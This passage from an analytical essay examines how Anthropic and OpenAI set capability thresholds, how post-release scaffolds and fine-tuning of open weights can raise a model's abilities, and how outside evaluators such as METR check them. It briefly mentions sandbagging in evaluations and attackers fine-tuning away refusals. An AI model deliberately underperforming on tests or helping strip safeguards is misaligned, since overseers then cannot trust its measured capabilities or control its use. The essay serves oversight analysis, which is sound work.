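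The two statements are compatible because the card is about one model, while the filing is about the overall rate of progress and what Anthropic expects from future models. The policy allows this because its acceleration test covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed. Including expected doublings provides a safety margin, since by the time benchmark results proved a doubling, the research responsible for it would already be months old.

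Some observers think Anthropic should have decided sooner. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read her colleagues' report and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. In a section of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here", he criticises the company's treatment of the same question in the Mythos 5.2 card.

Outsiders can't easily settle this argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing the details would help other companies speed up too.

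Anthropic's policy requires an external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has judged to cross the threshold for automated AI research. The company has declared the threshold met without naming any current model that crosses it. Because the review requirement depends on a model rather than a rate of progress, it's unclear whether it already applies.

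Scaffolds built after a model's release played no visible part in these decisions. METR's doubts about the July models came from data on Anthropic's progress and did not depend on evidence that a new scaffold had made an old Claude much better. Scaffolds may have contributed indirectly to that progress, because Anthropic's researchers use its models through them, but the public figures don't separate that contribution from the effect of new weights.

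### OpenAI's tests and the role of outside evaluators

In its strictest recent decision, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for a coming model, GPT-6 Astra. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. The framework's Critical level for cyber explicitly concerns a model equipped with tools, so OpenAI has to judge the scaffold as well as the model.

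A developer can also keep a margin by acting whenever a test can't rule out a capability. This way, the developer doesn't have to set the margin in points or months in advance. But the method works only if the tests are strong, because a weak scaffold makes it easier to rule out a capability by mistake.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that outsiders should decide whether a model has crossed that line. It points out that the GPT-5.5 system card names external evaluators for biology, cyber attacks and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), but none for self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI never explains how a "superhuman research-scientist" would differ from today's models, which already outperform people at some narrow tasks.

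Outside testing would help address conflicts of interest and find better scaffolds. A second team brings its own tools and habits, so it may get a result that the developer missed. It can still miss the best scaffold, especially if it has only a few weeks with the model.

METR has done this kind of work for OpenAI. In November 2025, it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through AI self-improvement, and that the same was true of further development along existing trends over the following six months. An advantage of expressing the margin as a period of progress is that later evidence can prove the forecast wrong.

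### Whether a margin and regular retests are enough

If scaffold gains after release are small and arrive slowly, a developer could keep a fixed margin below each threshold, retest every few months, and add safeguards if a model came too close. METR's experiment with GPT-4 and its later trials of Claude Code and Codex support this approach because neither found a clear gain from a better scaffold.

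In the earlier comparison of Claude models, the largest scaffold gain equaled about five months of model progress. A margin of six months' progress would have covered that gain, and a developer following Anthropic's current schedule would have reassessed the model within those six months.

Faster model progress makes the scaffold problem relatively smaller. If new models improve twice as fast, a scaffold's gain that used to equal three months of model progress equals only about six weeks of it. A developer will probably have released a stronger model, and had to assess its risks, before users have built an excellent scaffold for the old one. But this is reassuring only if the developer also updates the old model's safeguards.

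Critics can point to Opus 4.6, where a different scaffold more than doubled the result on a kernel-optimization task that Anthropic had chosen for its own safety tests. The gain was immediate and came from inside the company, which had better access to the model than any outsider. A margin based on average gains would not have covered a gain this large. It would need to only if one exceptional skill were enough to cross the threshold, and making kernels faster is only a small part of what a model would have to do to replace a research staff.

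Saturated tests are a more serious problem. A developer must measure its distance from a threshold to keep that distance fixed, and a model that passes every task could be just above the level of the test or far beyond it. Anthropic replaced the missing measurement first with staff opinions and then with estimates of its overall pace. Neither can easily detect when a new scaffold changes what a single released model can do.

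Retesting the same model with the same scaffold would mostly measure noise, so a useful retest has to include the best new public scaffolds, more attempts, and perhaps scaffolds written by newer agents. Such a retest need not cost much compared with training a model, but none of the company policies described above clearly requires one for a model that the company has not changed.

### Hosted models and released weights

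All of this assumes that a developer can act when a retest goes badly. If the model is hosted, meaning it runs on computers the developer controls, the developer can usually restrict who uses it, limit how much they use it, add filters or withdraw it. Anthropic offers one underlying model as Fable to everyone and as Mythos to vetted users, so it can adjust the safeguards without changing the weights.

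To keep control of a hosted model, the developer has to notice when something is wrong. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions that Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its safety classifiers. A developer can also lose control of a hosted model if someone steals the weights, so Anthropic's recommendations for the AI research threshold include protection against attackers backed by powerful states.

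A developer gives up these options when it publishes a model's weights. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could fine-tune the two models after release and that it would have no way to add protections or revoke access. Anyone can keep the weights and try new scaffolds on them indefinitely. The larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU and the smaller one runs on systems with 16 gigabytes of memory, so repeated attempts can be cheap.

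OpenAI first ran its standard threshold tests on gpt-oss-120b as released. The model did not reach the indicators for the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cyber attacks or self-improvement. The company then simulated an attacker by fine-tuning secret versions of the model for biology and chemistry and for cyber attacks, with its own advanced training methods. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviewed the results and concluded that even these versions did not reach the High threshold.

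This is a much stronger test than running the released model in one more scaffold, because it estimates what a capable attacker could achieve later. An attacker with weaker training methods would probably achieve less. The test can't cover every future attack, because the weights will remain available and attackers may eventually have better methods than OpenAI had in August 2025.

OpenAI also checked how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what was already possible. On most of its biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without such fine-tuning. This makes the release look less dangerous, but the argument weakens if every company uses it, because each new open model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

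The company did not report the same kind of attack for self-improvement. This is partly justified, because much of the danger in fine-tuning a model for biology comes from removing its refusals, whereas models readily help with ordinary AI research, so a normal test reveals more of their ability. But further training could teach a model to work longer or run better experiments. Users have legitimate reasons to train models this way, and good public practice tasks to use.

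Even without fine-tuning, these models' scores depend a good deal on how people run them. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b scored 47.9% with low reasoning effort and 62.4% with high effort, while the smaller model went from 37.4% to 60.7%. OpenAI warns that getting the best results requires handling the models' message format correctly, for example by removing the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. An outside scaffold that ignores this could make the models look weaker than they are until someone fixes it.

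In this case the margin for error was probably large. The larger model's best score was about the same as what Claude 3.7 Sonnet had achieved in a simple scaffold six months earlier, which is far below the level of a mid-career research engineer. For an open model much closer to the threshold, OpenAI would need to test with fine-tuning for AI research and its best scaffolds before release, because if a later test gave a worrying result, it could warn people but not recall the weights.
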